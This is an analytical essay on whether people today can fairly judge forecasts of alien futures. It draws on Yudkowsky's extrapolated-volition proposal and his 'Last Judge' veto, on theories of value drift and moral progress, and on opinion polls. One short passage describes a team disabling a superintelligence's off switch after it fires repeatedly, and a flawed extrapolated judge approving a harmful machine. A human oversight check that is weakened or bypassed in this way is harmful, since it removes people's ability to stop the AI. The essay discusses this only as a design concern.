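# Whether present-day people can fairly judge forecasts of radically different futures

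## The question, and two ways to misjudge a future

Some proposals for steering the long-term future, including some for advanced AI, would have people alive today read a forecast of a future world and decide whether it should come about. Suppose a panel of twelve people receives an accurate description of ordinary life in the year 2300. Hunger and most diseases are gone. People live for two or three centuries and almost never die by violence. Groups of about ten adults raise each child, and nobody keeps track of who the biological parents are. At about sixty, most people merge in groups of four or five friends, who pool their memories and carry on as a single person with several bodies. The panel must approve or reject this world, and history will take some other course if they reject it. Nine of the twelve vote to reject.

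The nine votes are hard to interpret. Past generations would probably have recoiled from much of the present, including parts that most people now count as improvements. The nine may have seen something wrong with 2300, or they may only have found it strange. The three approving votes are no more reliable. Anyone today can recognise long life and good health, but a future could have both and still be terrible in some way that a newcomer misses. In this report, evaluators are the people who judge a future, and an alien future is one whose practices, values or inhabitants differ greatly from those the evaluators know. The question is how far to trust evaluators' verdicts on alien futures.

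### Where the question comes from

The question arises in the theory of AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay for the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligent machine should do if its builders could control what it did. He proposed that it should act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up farther together. The machine would act only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agreed strongly enough. He meant this as a starting point, which could be replaced if humanity's extrapolated wishes were for something else.

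He preferred it to a list of good principles because whoever wrote the list might be wrong. Slavery once seemed normal to people who lived with it, and he suspected that some present custom would later look as bad. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article that Yudkowsky edited with others, raises the same worry by asking what the ancient Greeks could have done, if they had invented superintelligence, that would not have ruined the future in our eyes. The article supposes that if they had programmed in their own values, they would have had the machine pursue glorious deaths in combat. Telling it to do "what is right" would not have worked, because a programmer has to supply a question that a machine can compute. But they could have described the kinds of changes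 of mind that count as improvements, such as those that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better.

Lock-in threatens the Greeks' descendants. It occurs when one generation's values become fixed because later people cannot or will not revise them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out that the result is much the same if rulers could change their minds but never will. It favours a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which values become locked in at a certain time if many different values might have prevailed among powerful actors before then, but afterwards all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any outside it. Lock-in under this definition is a matter of degree.

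The Greeks, like anyone else, could still go wrong in carrying out the better plan. In 2004 Yudkowsky raised the possibility of the builders looking at the outcome before they start the machine, and at once asked, "should the past have a veto over the future?" He imagined Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. Abolitionists might have welcomed the end of slavery, but he thought most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and perhaps wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He wrote that something about the far future will horrify present people too, however good that future is.

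He then suggested a compromise in which the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the outcome and return a single bit, 1 or 0. This would let the judge stop the machine but not steer it. Yudkowsky left open whether such a judge was necessary, and thought later theory would probably settle the question. Elsewhere in the essay he relies on the idea more heavily. When a correspondent worries that a majority's extrapolated wishes might coerce a minority, he replies in part that the Last Judge would have to say yes first.

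In one of Yudkowsky's cases, a future majority might let infants develop into something other than human adults, reasoning that nobody has a right to force them. The judge would see the bereft parents, read the philosophers' justifications, and then have to decide whether this was reason to shut everything down. Yudkowsky said that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

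Arbital returns to the example of the Greeks to show the risks of looking at the future their machine would create and of refusing to look. If they build the better mechanism and peek at the result, they are horrified to find no glorious deaths in it. If they refuse to peek on principle and the mechanism has a fault, the machine turns their world into paperclips. The article suggests having a single volunteer look and answer 1 or 0. The volunteer could pass nothing else to the programmers, perhaps because the room contains explosives that go off if the answer is 0.

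### Four possible results

An evaluator can approve or reject, and the future can be good or bad.

| | The future is good | The future is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators approve it** | True acceptance | False acceptance |
| **Evaluators reject it** | False rejection | True rejection |

Greeks who cancel a good future because it lacks deaths in battle make a false rejection. Status quo bias, a preference for the current state of affairs merely because it exists, is one suspected cause of such errors.

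*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* is concerned with false acceptance. It assumes that the judge would be an extrapolated version of a person, whereas Yudkowsky seems to have meant an ordinary living person in his 2004 text. In the essay's main example, designers try to extrapolate a man called Steve but have a mistaken idea of what a human mind is, so their procedure produces a mind that is not really Steve's. This mind understands exactly what has happened. Because it knows that it does not derive from a human being, it feels uncomfortable vetoing anything that humans began, and it approves a machine that may go on to hurt Steve as much as possible. Steve would not have objected either, because he never saw what was wrong with the plan. The example is contrived, but part of it applies to ordinary judges, since a judge who shares the designers' blind spot will approve whatever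 they approved.

How much harm each error does depends on what happens next. Yudkowsky thought refusal did little harm, since until the machine is irrevocably in motion, anyone can say no and leave humanity no worse off than before. He would allow the programmers about three attempts. If another attempt follows, a false rejection causes some delay. If present values will instead stay in force for good, the false rejection is itself a kind of lock-in, and humanity loses everything that would have made the rejected future better. If people wrongly accept a locked-in future, nobody can reverse the decision.

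### Mistakes about facts and mistakes about value

Yudkowsky introduces his proposal with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Nothing is wrong with what Fred wants, and one piece of information would change his choice.

Evaluators can make Fred's mistake even when a forecast is accurate, because no description is complete and readers fill the gaps. A panellist might vote against 2300 because she imagines the merged people trapped in one another's heads. If they can in fact separate whenever they like, and a few do, she is wrong about what the future would be like. Another panellist may know this and still think that merging is an abomination. If he is wrong, he is wrong about whether the future is good, and more detail about 2300 will not correct his mistake.

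Yudkowsky also gives a case of this second sort. Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. His real motive is hatred, though he believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. Fred lacks knowledge of himself and time to become the person he would like to be, and learning more facts about Steve would not change his decision.

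Longer descriptions and the chance to ask questions will correct many errors of fact, but errors of value need argument or experience, perhaps more than one lifetime allows. Yudkowsky used the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain to someone what their extrapolated self would want. At short distance, the person would agree as soon as they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious. At long distance, the conclusion would be incomprehensible to them. A Last Judge who has only an afternoon can deal with short distances and perhaps a few medium ones.

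In practice the two kinds occur together. The disgust that Yudkowsky attributes to the abolitionists of 1800 might have rested partly on false beliefs about what interracial marriage would do to families, but some of it might have remained even after those beliefs were corrected.

### Four standards for a fair verdict

We have not yet defined "good", and we can't fill in the table of errors without a definition. There are at least four candidates, and whether the panel's vote on 2300 was a mistake depends on which one we use.

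The evaluators' informed present values are the most modest standard. A verdict is correct by this standard if the evaluator would still give it, with her values unchanged, once she knew all the relevant facts about the future. If the nine who voted no care deeply about remaining separate people, and no fact about merging would change that, their rejection is correct. But this standard can detect only errors of fact, so the Greeks' veto was also correct if they fully understood a peaceful world and still missed the glorious deaths.

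Reflection is a more demanding test, based on what the evaluator would conclude after hearing the arguments, thinking for as long as she needed and coming to understand her own motives. Yudkowsky's proposal is a collective version of it. If the nine would decide after years of thought that what they valued in being separate was memory, affection and unfinished projects, all of which merged people keep, then their vote was a false rejection. But there is no single agreed procedure for reflection. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that there are very many ways to map a person onto an idealised mind and that none is objectively correct. Yudkowsky allowed that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable end points, and was content so long as each was a nice place to live.

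One could also count a verdict correct if it matches how the people of 2300 would judge their own world by their own values. If they like it, the panel was wrong again to reject it. But their approval can be very weak evidence that their world is good. Arbital mentions that people a thousand years from now might have accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. Forethought describes a dictatorship that needs no surveillance because its rulers have designed a population that endorses them. Even in ordinary life, people often come to like what they have because they have adjusted to it, which philosophers call adaptive preference.

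Finally, a future might be good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks of it, whether now, then or after reflection. Perhaps the existence of many separate persons has value in itself, though nobody in the story ever notices this value, and merging destroys it. If so, the nine were right, even if their only reason was that merging disgusted them.

The same nine votes are therefore right by informed present values and by independent goodness, and wrong by reflection and by the inhabitants' values. Not everyone accepts that all four standards can yield different verdicts. Arbital defends a theory on which "right", when a given speaker uses it, just means what that speaker would want with full knowledge, all the arguments and perfect self-knowledge. Anyone who accepts this has no separate standard of independent goodness. Others will think that a person could reflect flawlessly from a bad starting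 point and still reach bad conclusions.

### What a rejection is worth

Whichever standard one picks, there is a further question of how much can be learned from a verdict. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 20% of strange futures are good and 80% are bad, and that a panel rejects 90% of the bad ones and 80% of the good ones. Out of 100 strange futures:

| | Panel rejects | Panel approves | Total |
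|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad futures** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| **Good futures** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **Total** | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The panel rejects 88 futures, of which 72, or about 82%, are bad. Before the vote, the chance that a given future was bad was 80%, so a rejection raises it by about two percentage points.

The panel rejects nine in ten bad futures, but it also rejects eight in ten good ones, so a rejection makes a future only slightly more likely to be bad. It multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two rates, 0.9/0.8 or 1.125, which moves them from 4 to 1 to 4.5 to 1. The panel's overall score is also misleading. It judges 76 futures out of 100 correctly, while rejecting every future would get 80 right. Yudkowsky's judge returns one bit in the sense of a single 1 or 0. In information theory, a bit measures how much uncertainty a message removes, and by that measure this panel's answer is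 worth on average about a hundredth of a bit.

An approval is more informative, raising the chance that the future is good from 20% to 33%, because the panel approves only 12 futures and 4 of them are good. Still, a sponsor who built whatever the panel approved would build a bad world two times out of three.

If the panel instead rejects only 20% of the good futures and nothing else changes, a rejection raises the chance that the future is bad from 80% to about 95%, and an approval raises the chance that it is good to 67%. The improvement comes entirely from rejecting fewer good futures that look strange. If Yudkowsky is right that any far future will horrify present people, a judge who votes purely on horror will reject every future, so a rejection will leave the chance that the future is bad at 80%. This is a good reason to want a judge known for tolerance.

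Adding judges helps less when they tend to make the same errors. If twelve evaluators had the original rates of 90% and 80% and made their errors independently, a unanimous rejection would put the chance of a bad future at about 94%. But twelve people who grew up in the same century are likely to recoil from the same things, in which case the additional votes add little to the first.

Fairness can be understood as how much an evaluator's verdict depends on whether the future is good. A kind, open-minded panel could be unfair in this sense, and a bigoted one could in principle be fair. Fairness also matters in practice, because a panel that rejects 88 futures in 100 risks being disabled. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes a sensible team that disables its off switch after it fires repeatedly, because the team reasonably but wrongly concludes that the switch is faulty.

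Both rejection rates depend on whose values set the standard. Evaluators who read carefully might score very well by their own informed present values but very badly by the values of people in 2300. Nobody can measure either rate for the year 2300. The closest available substitute is to look at how people from the past would judge the present.

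## The argument from visitors out of the past

In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky imagined bringing Benjamin Franklin from the eighteenth century to the early twenty-first. He thought Franklin, who was smart and forward-looking, would probably agree that life had improved but would still be amazed, disgusted and frightened. In his view, anyone who doubts this overestimates how normal our own time is. By "eutopia" he meant a place that really is good, unlike the safe and rather dull utopias of literature, and he concluded that such a place would shock us much as our world would shock Franklin.

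The argument has five steps:

1. Life today is better than life in Franklin's time.
2. Franklin would still be shocked if he arrived here with no time to adapt.
3. Some of the things that shocked him would be improvements.
4. A good future will differ from our present in much the way that our present differs from Franklin's.
5. So a good future would shock us, and would do so partly because it is better.

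Anyone who accepts all this has a reason to distrust her own horror when she reads a forecast.

### Testing the steps

Almost everyone grants that life has improved since Franklin's day, but the argument needs a standard by which Franklin's own judgment could be wrong. His informed values can't provide one, so the argument has to appeal to what he would value after reflection, what people living now value, or what is good regardless of anyone's values. Longer lives and fewer child deaths are improvements by any of these standards. Equal rights for women are an improvement by the first only if reflection would have led Franklin to support them. That is plausible, but nobody can check it.

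Nobody can check Franklin's shock either, and opinion polls on practices that later changed go back only to the twentieth century. Yudkowsky's evidence concerns how people today react to the past. Films from the 1940s and 1950s, in which a man may slap a woman, seem more alien to him than modern films set centuries ahead. He also notes that people in the sixteenth century burned cats for entertainment. He anticipates the objection that this shows only that the past disturbs us. He answers that we read history as a movement from absurd conditions to normal ones, so we don't notice how odd we are. That explains why we might overlook Franklin's shock, but it doesn't show that he would feel any.

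Readers of *Value evolution*, an online essay about whether morality has improved, argued over this point. One thought that a modern person sent to the Middle Ages would be horrified by the torture, whereas a medieval visitor to the present would mostly be surprised that we keep order without it, because people of his time accepted cruelty as the only way to prevent something worse. On this view, much of Franklin's disgust would rest on factual mistakes and would fade once he had looked around. Others replied that the visitor would be appalled by interracial marriage and by women in authority over men. One compared him to people today who think criminals deserve to suffer whatever the effect on crime, and who would be appalled by a future that treated offenders kindly even if crime stayed low. The comparison is useful because it shows that people can value a practice for its own sake even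 when they defend it as a means.

The visitor's judgment also depends on which part of the present he hears about. If a European nobleman of 1500 heard that every house has hot water, ordinary people cross the world in hours, and lives last eighty years, he might well think this was paradise. He would have much more trouble finding a change in norms that he liked. He would approve of a forecast that listed only material gains, but perhaps not of one that described how people marry, worship and obey.

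Some people in the past did forecast coming changes and disliked them. *The Doomers Were Right* (2025) collects warnings that coffee houses would upset the social order, that machines would put textile workers out of work, that easier divorce would produce more of it, and that writing would weaken memory. The essay claims that these warnings largely came true by the warners' own values, and that later generations didn't mind. This fits Franklin's case well, since the judges foresaw roughly what would happen and still disagreed with their descendants about whether it was bad. But the examples are hand-picked, and the essay concedes that many warners got the details wrong. For example, some rebels did meet over coffee, but that is far from the 'destruction of society' that was forecast.

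Franklin would also find much in the present that is no improvement, such as nuclear weapons and old people living apart from their families. The argument requires only that some of his shock come from real improvements, which is easy to believe given eighteenth-century views of race and women.

The claim that our position resembles Franklin's is harder to defend, because it extrapolates from one period of history to an unknown future. We might be less easily shocked than he would be, because we know that values change and have read a lot of science fiction. Or we might be shocked far more, if people start to alter their minds and bodies. A future could also be good without being very strange. If people cured most diseases, ended poverty and changed little else, few evaluators would recoil. The argument makes it likely that many good futures would shock us, especially distant ones, but not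 that all of them would.

Yudkowsky himself called the reverse inference, "I shock you therefore I'm right," an annoying non-sequitur, because most possible changes make things worse and very few discomforts come from things getting better. If improvements and other changes shock evaluators equally often, the shock doesn't help distinguish them, as with the judge who votes purely on horror.

### A better world that offended its author

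Yudkowsky also tried to design a better future, for a work of fiction, in which he would be as out of place as Franklin would be in ours. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he added it, and he never deliberately made the world worse. For example, he believed strongly in science as public knowledge, so he got rid of textbooks. In his invented world it is rude to discuss science in public, for the same reason it is rude to tell someone how a film ends.

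The result appealed to him more than any of his serious proposals, which he had designed to look sober and frighten nobody. He began to think that textbooks might take the fun out of science, and that personal competition, which he had regarded as a zero-sum game, might be a legitimate motive. He wondered whether his older, more reassuring visions were better suited to people who live in constant danger of death than to people who no longer do.

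Yudkowsky's account is one person's report about a world he made up, and he included only ideas he could see a case for, so it is not very surprising that he came round to some of them. It does show that offence can fade without any new fact about the world, but it is unclear whether his later opinion was better. He said he had to make a serious effort not to be seduced, and suspected that picturing one's ideal future in much detail is unwise. An evaluator who spends a month with a forecast might lose a prejudice or her judgment, and the two could feel the same to her. Yudkowsky tried to repeat the exercise and could not think of another world that shocked him as much.

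### What moves when values change

In the Franklin story, the difference between then and now is one large improvement. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, divides it into progress and what he calls degeneration. He counts it as progress when other people's values move towards ours or the state of the world moves towards what we prefer, and as degeneration when people's values move away from ours. He thinks all of these changes have been happening at once and will continue.

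His clearest cases of progress are those in which people who used to be treated badly are now treated better. He asks whether it would be better for someone not to be a slave if that person would benefit from freedom and society would lose nothing. He thinks almost everyone in history would have said yes, and that most defenders of slavery relied on the false belief that slaves were better off enslaved, or on benefits to other people. If he is right, Franklin's contemporaries already had values that supported abolition, and mainly needed to correct their factual beliefs.

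Armstrong's main example of the opposite is community and extended family. Many people in the past would be horrified that we don't see our second cousins every fortnight, and that we gossip about celebrities instead of our neighbours. He imagines a similar complaint about honour. The visitor admits that our courts are fairer and more efficient than private revenge, but can't understand how we became so meek, and no further fact will resolve his complaint. The same goes for the balance between pride and humility, or between honesty and tact. Different cultures strike these balances differently, and nothing suggests that the balances keep getting better.

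The line between these groups is less clear than Armstrong makes it. When the Southern states seceded from the US, William Harris, speaking for Mississippi, declared that the state would rather see its white population die to the last child than live as equals with black people. Some people apparently valued racial hierarchy for its own sake, as others value family loyalty, and not because they misjudged the consequences. Looser family ties may also have benefits, since strong ones can encourage nepotism and organised crime. If so, part of what looks like degeneration is a better way of getting something our ancestors also wanted.

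Armstrong's division is still useful for reading a forecast. In the imagined world of 2300, Franklin, the panel and the inhabitants would all recognise the end of hunger as a gain. People in that world have also lost interest in who their biological parents are, which is a change like the loss of second cousins. A panellist who dislikes this change may be reporting a real difference in values, and her ancestors' error about slavery is little evidence of whether she is wrong here.

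However, it is odd to call movement away from our values degeneration. If values merely drift, later values are different from ours but no worse, and for the same reason earlier values were no worse.

### How drift can look like progress

Suppose that values have no tendency to improve and instead follow a random walk. Each generation starts from its parents' position on some issue and moves one unit up or down, with equal chances and regardless of earlier moves. The total change over *t* generations is the sum of *t* steps. Squaring that sum gives the squares of the individual steps, each equal to 1, plus products of different steps, which average zero because each is as likely to be −1 as +1. The expected squared distance between two generations is therefore *t*, the number of generations between them.

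Here are the expected squared distances as three different generations would measure them:

| | Generation 0 | Generation 4 | Generation 8 | Generation 12 | Generation 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured from generation 4** | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **Measured from generation 8** | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| **Measured from generation 12** | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In every row, the distance falls to zero at the generation doing the measuring and then rises again. People in generation 8 see their ancestors as moving steadily closer to the right view and their descendants as abandoning it. People in generation 12 see generation 8 as a step toward their own view, even though nothing has improved at any point.

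These figures are averages. On a single issue, a later generation may by chance return to an earlier one's position, but over many independent issues the pattern will usually be clear. The pattern also holds for steps of other sizes. If the average squared step is *s*², the expected squared distance after *t* steps is *s*²*t*.

Every generation will even get the impression that morality improved slowly for ages and then very fast just before its own time. The typical distance, which is the square root of the expected squared distance, is 4 units for ancestors sixteen generations back, 3 for those nine back, 2 for those four back, and 1 for parents. It therefore took seven generations for the distance to shrink from 4 units to 3, but only one for it to shrink from 1 to 0.

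Drift alone would therefore be enough to make our world shock Franklin and the future shock us. A version of Yudkowsky's conclusion holds without the premise that life has improved, but it loses its point, because a person who recoils from values that have only drifted isn't overlooking anything good.

### Telling progress from drift

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) proposes a way to test whether cultures' values drift or move toward correct ones. He imagines 26 issues on which a culture can stand anywhere from −1 to +1. One society might value racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. If values drift, no position should be especially hard to leave, and trends should be temporary and run in different directions in different cultures. If instead there is a correct value, say +0.8, and cultures slowly find it, those near it should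 stay or return after straying, and a culture at −0.6 should move up with some setbacks. Schwitzgebel calls such values magnetic. He suggests looking for them by surveying many cultures over centuries or millennia and asking, for instance, whether societies that come to value democratic representation tend to keep valuing it. He thinks such a survey would be difficult to do well, and he outlines the test but reports no results.

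The model above changes slightly if values are limited to a scale from −1 to +1. Values then can't drift indefinitely, so the distances between generations level off. If positions end up spread evenly over the scale, the expected squared distance between two generations far apart in time settles at two thirds, and people from two thousand years ago seem no stranger than people from a thousand years ago.

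The growth of distances over time gives another test for a trend, at least before values get near the ends of the scale. Suppose each generation moves up one unit with a probability of three quarters and down one unit with a probability of one quarter. The average step is then half a unit up, and the expected squared distance after *t* generations is 0.75*t* + 0.25*t*². This is 1 after one generation, 7 after four and 76 after sixteen, compared with 1, 4 and 16 under pure drift. Squared distances that grow much faster than the number of generations are evidence of a trend. So would be several isolated cultures that start far apart and end up close together, because independent drift pushes them apart on average.

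Michael Huemer, a philosopher who defends objective moral truth, thinks history provides evidence for it. Attitudes to war, slavery, torture, women's suffrage, colonisation and several other matters have, he says, moved in the same liberal direction for centuries in nearly every country. He explains this trend as societies slowly discovering what is right, and denies that it is a random walk.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Testing Moral Progress*, accepts the trend but rejects moral learning as its explanation. People who learn rationally can't foresee which way their own opinion will move, because if they could, they would change it at once. Their estimates should therefore follow a random walk, and a steady trend suggests a cause other than learning. Hanson adds that people who know one another's moral beliefs should learn from them, so moral learning can't explain much of the difference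 between countries at any one time.

His point about random walks needs a qualification. Suppose a woman thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. Before the first toss, she expects her confidence that it has two heads to stay at 50% on average. But if it does have two heads, her confidence will rise to 67%, 80% and 89% over the first three tosses, and anyone who already knows the truth will see a steady trend. So Huemer can say that our ancestors were learning rationally and that the trend is visible only to us, though this assumes that we know the truth.

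Hanson's other evidence is stronger. In studies of how national values vary, one of the two main factors is closely correlated with average national wealth. Nations score higher on it as they grow richer, and a sudden jump in wealth brings a jump in the score. Within a nation, though, people who hold these values more strongly are not richer. Hanson thinks that wealth changes values in predictable ways and that this accounts for most of what Huemer describes. He also doubts that values have converged at all, since opinions may vary as much now as they did thousands of years ago. Even if he is right about wealth, it could improve people's moral judgment, perhaps because people who don't fear starving find it easier to consider others. The correlation doesn't show whether wealth does that or simply changes their tastes.

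Evidence of a trend would refute pure drift, but it would take a further argument to show that the trend is towards something good. Hanno Sauer attempts one in *Moral Teleology*, arguing that some mechanisms consistently drive societies towards moral improvement and that the right institutions can strengthen the pressure. *Value evolution*, by contrast, denies that any evidence could show that values have improved. It challenges readers to describe a society that believes for a hundred years that its ancestors had better values without adopting them. One reader pointed out that most societies have believed in moral decline, as the Greeks did with their Ages of Man. Another replied that those societies thought their ancestors had lived up to shared standards more faithfully, not that their ancestors had better standards. The challenge does show that a society's approval of its own values is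 not evidence of progress. It doesn't affect Schwitzgebel's test, because magnetic values would show up whether or not anybody approved of them.

In the more recent *Beware Moral Fashion*, Hanson worries that this wandering does harm. He argues that people gain status by starting or joining new fashions early. Fashion thrives where nobody can prove which option is better, which is why clothes, music and politics have many fashions and screws and nails have few. Centuries ago, he argues, there were hundreds of thousands of small, poor cultures, and famine, disease and war eliminated those whose morals served them badly. Now there are few cultures and little such pressure, and activists gain status by changing morals, so morals wander without obvious limits. He describes this as a random walk that can have a trend, since its average step need not be zero. One reader objected that the walk has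 a clear direction, roughly towards utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total wellbeing.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of his 2024 talk, traces the idea to his view that evolution between species does more for adaptation than evolution within a species. He thinks the same is true of cultures, so a world with very few cultures has lost most of its protection. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he adds that we often pick up values by guessing the general principle behind other people's particular acts, and because we guess differently, copying introduces errors each time.

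If Hanson is right, Franklin's disgust deserves some respect, because his morals had passed a test that ours have not faced. But the test was one of survival, and a culture that prizes conquest and treats its women as property may survive very well. Passing it is therefore a reason to consult Franklin about which societies will last, but a much weaker reason to consult him about which are good. Hanson also applies the worry to himself. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes a passage in which he writes that he can no longer stay loyal to his own culture's norms and status markers.

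### Whether "moral progress" is circular

Critics raised the drift objection to Holden Karnofsky's essay *Future-Proof Ethics*, in which he tried to make ethical choices that would still look good after a great deal of moral progress. They said the idea was circular. In their view, we call the acceptance of homosexuality progress because we judge the past by today's standards, and future people will judge us by theirs, so they asked why anyone should care what future people think.

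In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky answers that by progress he means changes the reader would count as progress, whether because they come closer to an objective truth, because they result from better knowledge and reasoning, or for some other good reason. He doesn't mean whatever changes happen to come. He calls himself a "quasi-realist". He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares a great deal about what he would think after more learning and reflection, much as someone can regard taste in art as subjective and still want better taste. He expects most people to feel that the acceptance of homosexuality was more than a random change, and says he has a deep disagreement with those who don't.

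This removes the circle, because later no longer means better by definition. But it leaves a problem that a reader of *Future-Proof Ethics* had already raised. A conservative Christian from several centuries ago would find today's society very sinful, and it is hard to see what would compel him to think otherwise. From the outside, nobody can tell whether a morality is better than earlier ones or merely different. Karnofsky could reply that the Christian is wrong about some facts, so another reader replaced the Christian with followers of Confucianism, Jainism and Buddhism who had no supernatural beliefs. This reader thought they would also see steep decline.

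A defender of later moralities answered that they have real advantages because later people know more, no longer believe in witches, and have seen how earlier ideas turned out. The defender added that moral concern has spread to more and more people, which does not look like chance. A critic replied that moral concern has shrunk in some ways, since we no longer care about the wishes of ghosts and dead ancestors. The defender counted that as progress in knowledge, because ghosts don't exist.

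He then raised the hardest case himself, a future where babies grow in artificial wombs and are so plentiful that parents might raise several for three months, keep the one with the best temperament and painlessly kill the others. Technology may have corrupted these people, or it may have freed them from a belief of ours that was never well founded. He leaned towards taking the second possibility seriously but admitted he had no definite answer.

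Karnofsky's definition does not settle the case either. Under it, an evaluator again applies the standard of reflection, asking whether she would endorse the practice after more learning and reflection. Two evaluators could answer differently without either having made a mistake. The definition does give her a reason not to approve of something merely because people in the future do.

### Whether past progress predicts more

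Even if there has been real moral progress, it may not continue until nearly everyone agrees on what is good. If people could expect such agreement, evaluators could trust the future more than themselves, but William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against expecting it in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They have in mind a demanding kind of convergence, in which most people with power form an accurate view of what makes a future good and are motivated to bring it about.

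They begin with the drift model's point that the historical trend towards modern values is trivial. They then offer rival explanations of the trend. One is that a single wave of liberal values happened to win. Different values might have spread if China had had the industrial revolution or Germany had won the Second World War. Another is that liberal values suit industrial and post-industrial economies, in which case the trend may stop when the economy changes, for instance if advanced AI leaves human labour without economic value. A third is that global trade and the fear of war may have rewarded conformity. None of these explanations gives a reason to expect further improvement. The counterfactual histories are guesses, but the argument only requires them to be about as plausible as the idea that humanity has been getting wiser.

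MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that people overlook moral decline, partly because pointing it out often means defending an unpopular view. They give examples of what might count as decline to a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing across everyone who ever lives. If American women had gone on having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people, most of whom would presumably be glad to be alive. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and it now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. They accept that a utilitarian could dispute each example, and say that people with other moral views would have their own lists.

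Even a mechanism that really did produce progress might leave some groups out. Slaves, women and workers won better treatment largely by organising, protesting and persuading. Chickens, which people kill at a rate of about 200 million a day, can't do that. Future engineers could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, but that servitude might still be wrong. People who never come into existence can't object either. A forecast in which nobody protests would reassure most panels of evaluators, but in these cases the absence of protest would be very little evidence that nothing is wrong.

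They think present agreement is no better guide. People with very different outlooks all want health and wealth, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values pleasant experience above all will want a different world from someone who values satisfying people's desires. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. In the drift model, if each walker takes independent steps of one unit, the expected squared distance between them after *t* steps is 2*t*, so after a hundred steps they are typically about 14 units apart.

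MacAskill and Moorhouse add an argument that doesn't depend on history. If there is an objective moral truth, it would probably strike most people as weird and even alien, so they might learn it and not act on it, or prefer not to learn it. Yudkowsky's expectation about good futures would then have a deeper basis than Franklin's reaction, because people living in a future could recoil from the best version of it as readily as we do. If there is no such truth, they see little reason why people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways should all reach the same view. How much this matters depends on their claim in a companion essay, *No Easy Eutopia*, that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. Someone who thinks many different futures would be nearly as good as the best can accept a lot of disagreement.

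## Past opinion in surveys and in models trained on old text

Twentieth-century pollsters questioned people born in the nineteenth century about practices that are now ordinary. When Gallup first asked Americans in 1958 whether they approved of marriage between Black and white people, 4% did. By 2021 the figure was 94%, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%*. Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages* reports that more people disapproved than approved until 1983. Approval did not pass half until 1997, thirty years after the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans.

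A panel of Americans in 1958 would have overwhelmingly rejected this feature of our world if asked to vote on that feature alone. By the values of people today, that would have been a false rejection. It might also have been false by the panel's own informed values, depending on how many of the objections rested on factual mistakes. The poll doesn't show how many did, because it recorded answers without reasons.

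Opinion on same-sex relations changed faster and has recently reversed a little. Fortune (2026) reports that 27% of American adults supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996. Support peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023, and Gallup now puts it at 65%. *Support for LGBTQ Issues Falls From Biden-Era High* (Draeger, 2026) reports that 40% said gay or lesbian relations were morally acceptable in 2001, when Gallup first asked.

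| Share of US adults who | First figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve of Black–white marriage** | 4% (1958) | 94% (2021) |
| **Support legal same-sex marriage** | 27% (1996) | 65% (2026) |
| **Call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable** | 40% (2001) | 62% (2026) |

The recent fall in support for same-sex marriage is mostly among Republicans. Gallup found that 55% of them supported it in both 2021 and 2022, but only 37% did by May 2026, while the views of Democrats and independents hardly changed. The values of a future's inhabitants can change too, so a forecast of how people in 2300 judge their own world gives their opinion in one year, and their children may disagree. On Schwitzgebel's test, a value that attracts cultures should be hard to abandon once they reach it. Approval of interracial marriage has fit that pattern so far, though sixty years in one country is very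 little evidence.

The wording of an old survey question can also be evidence of past opinion. In 1936 Gallup asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money "if she has a husband capable of supporting her". Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues quote the question in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) and put it to a language model. The pollsters evidently expected disagreement on a question that few people today would think to ask.

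This evidence does not show how often people in the past would have rejected the present, because it comes from looking for practices that people used to condemn and now accept. A fair estimate would need a sample of everything about present life, including hot water and eye tests, and most of that would have bothered nobody in 1958. The polls do show that nearly a whole population can withhold approval from something that nearly everyone later accepts.

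### Changing minds and changing generations

National opinion can shift because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Gallup questions a new sample each time, so it doesn't track individuals, but arithmetic can sometimes rule out one of the explanations.

Survey totals can't show whether individuals changed their minds about interracial marriage. Approval rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021, but someone who was 21 in 1958 was 84 in 2021, and nearly all the adults of 1958 had died by then. The total could have risen this much even if every one of them had kept the same opinion for life, though many of them may also have changed their minds.

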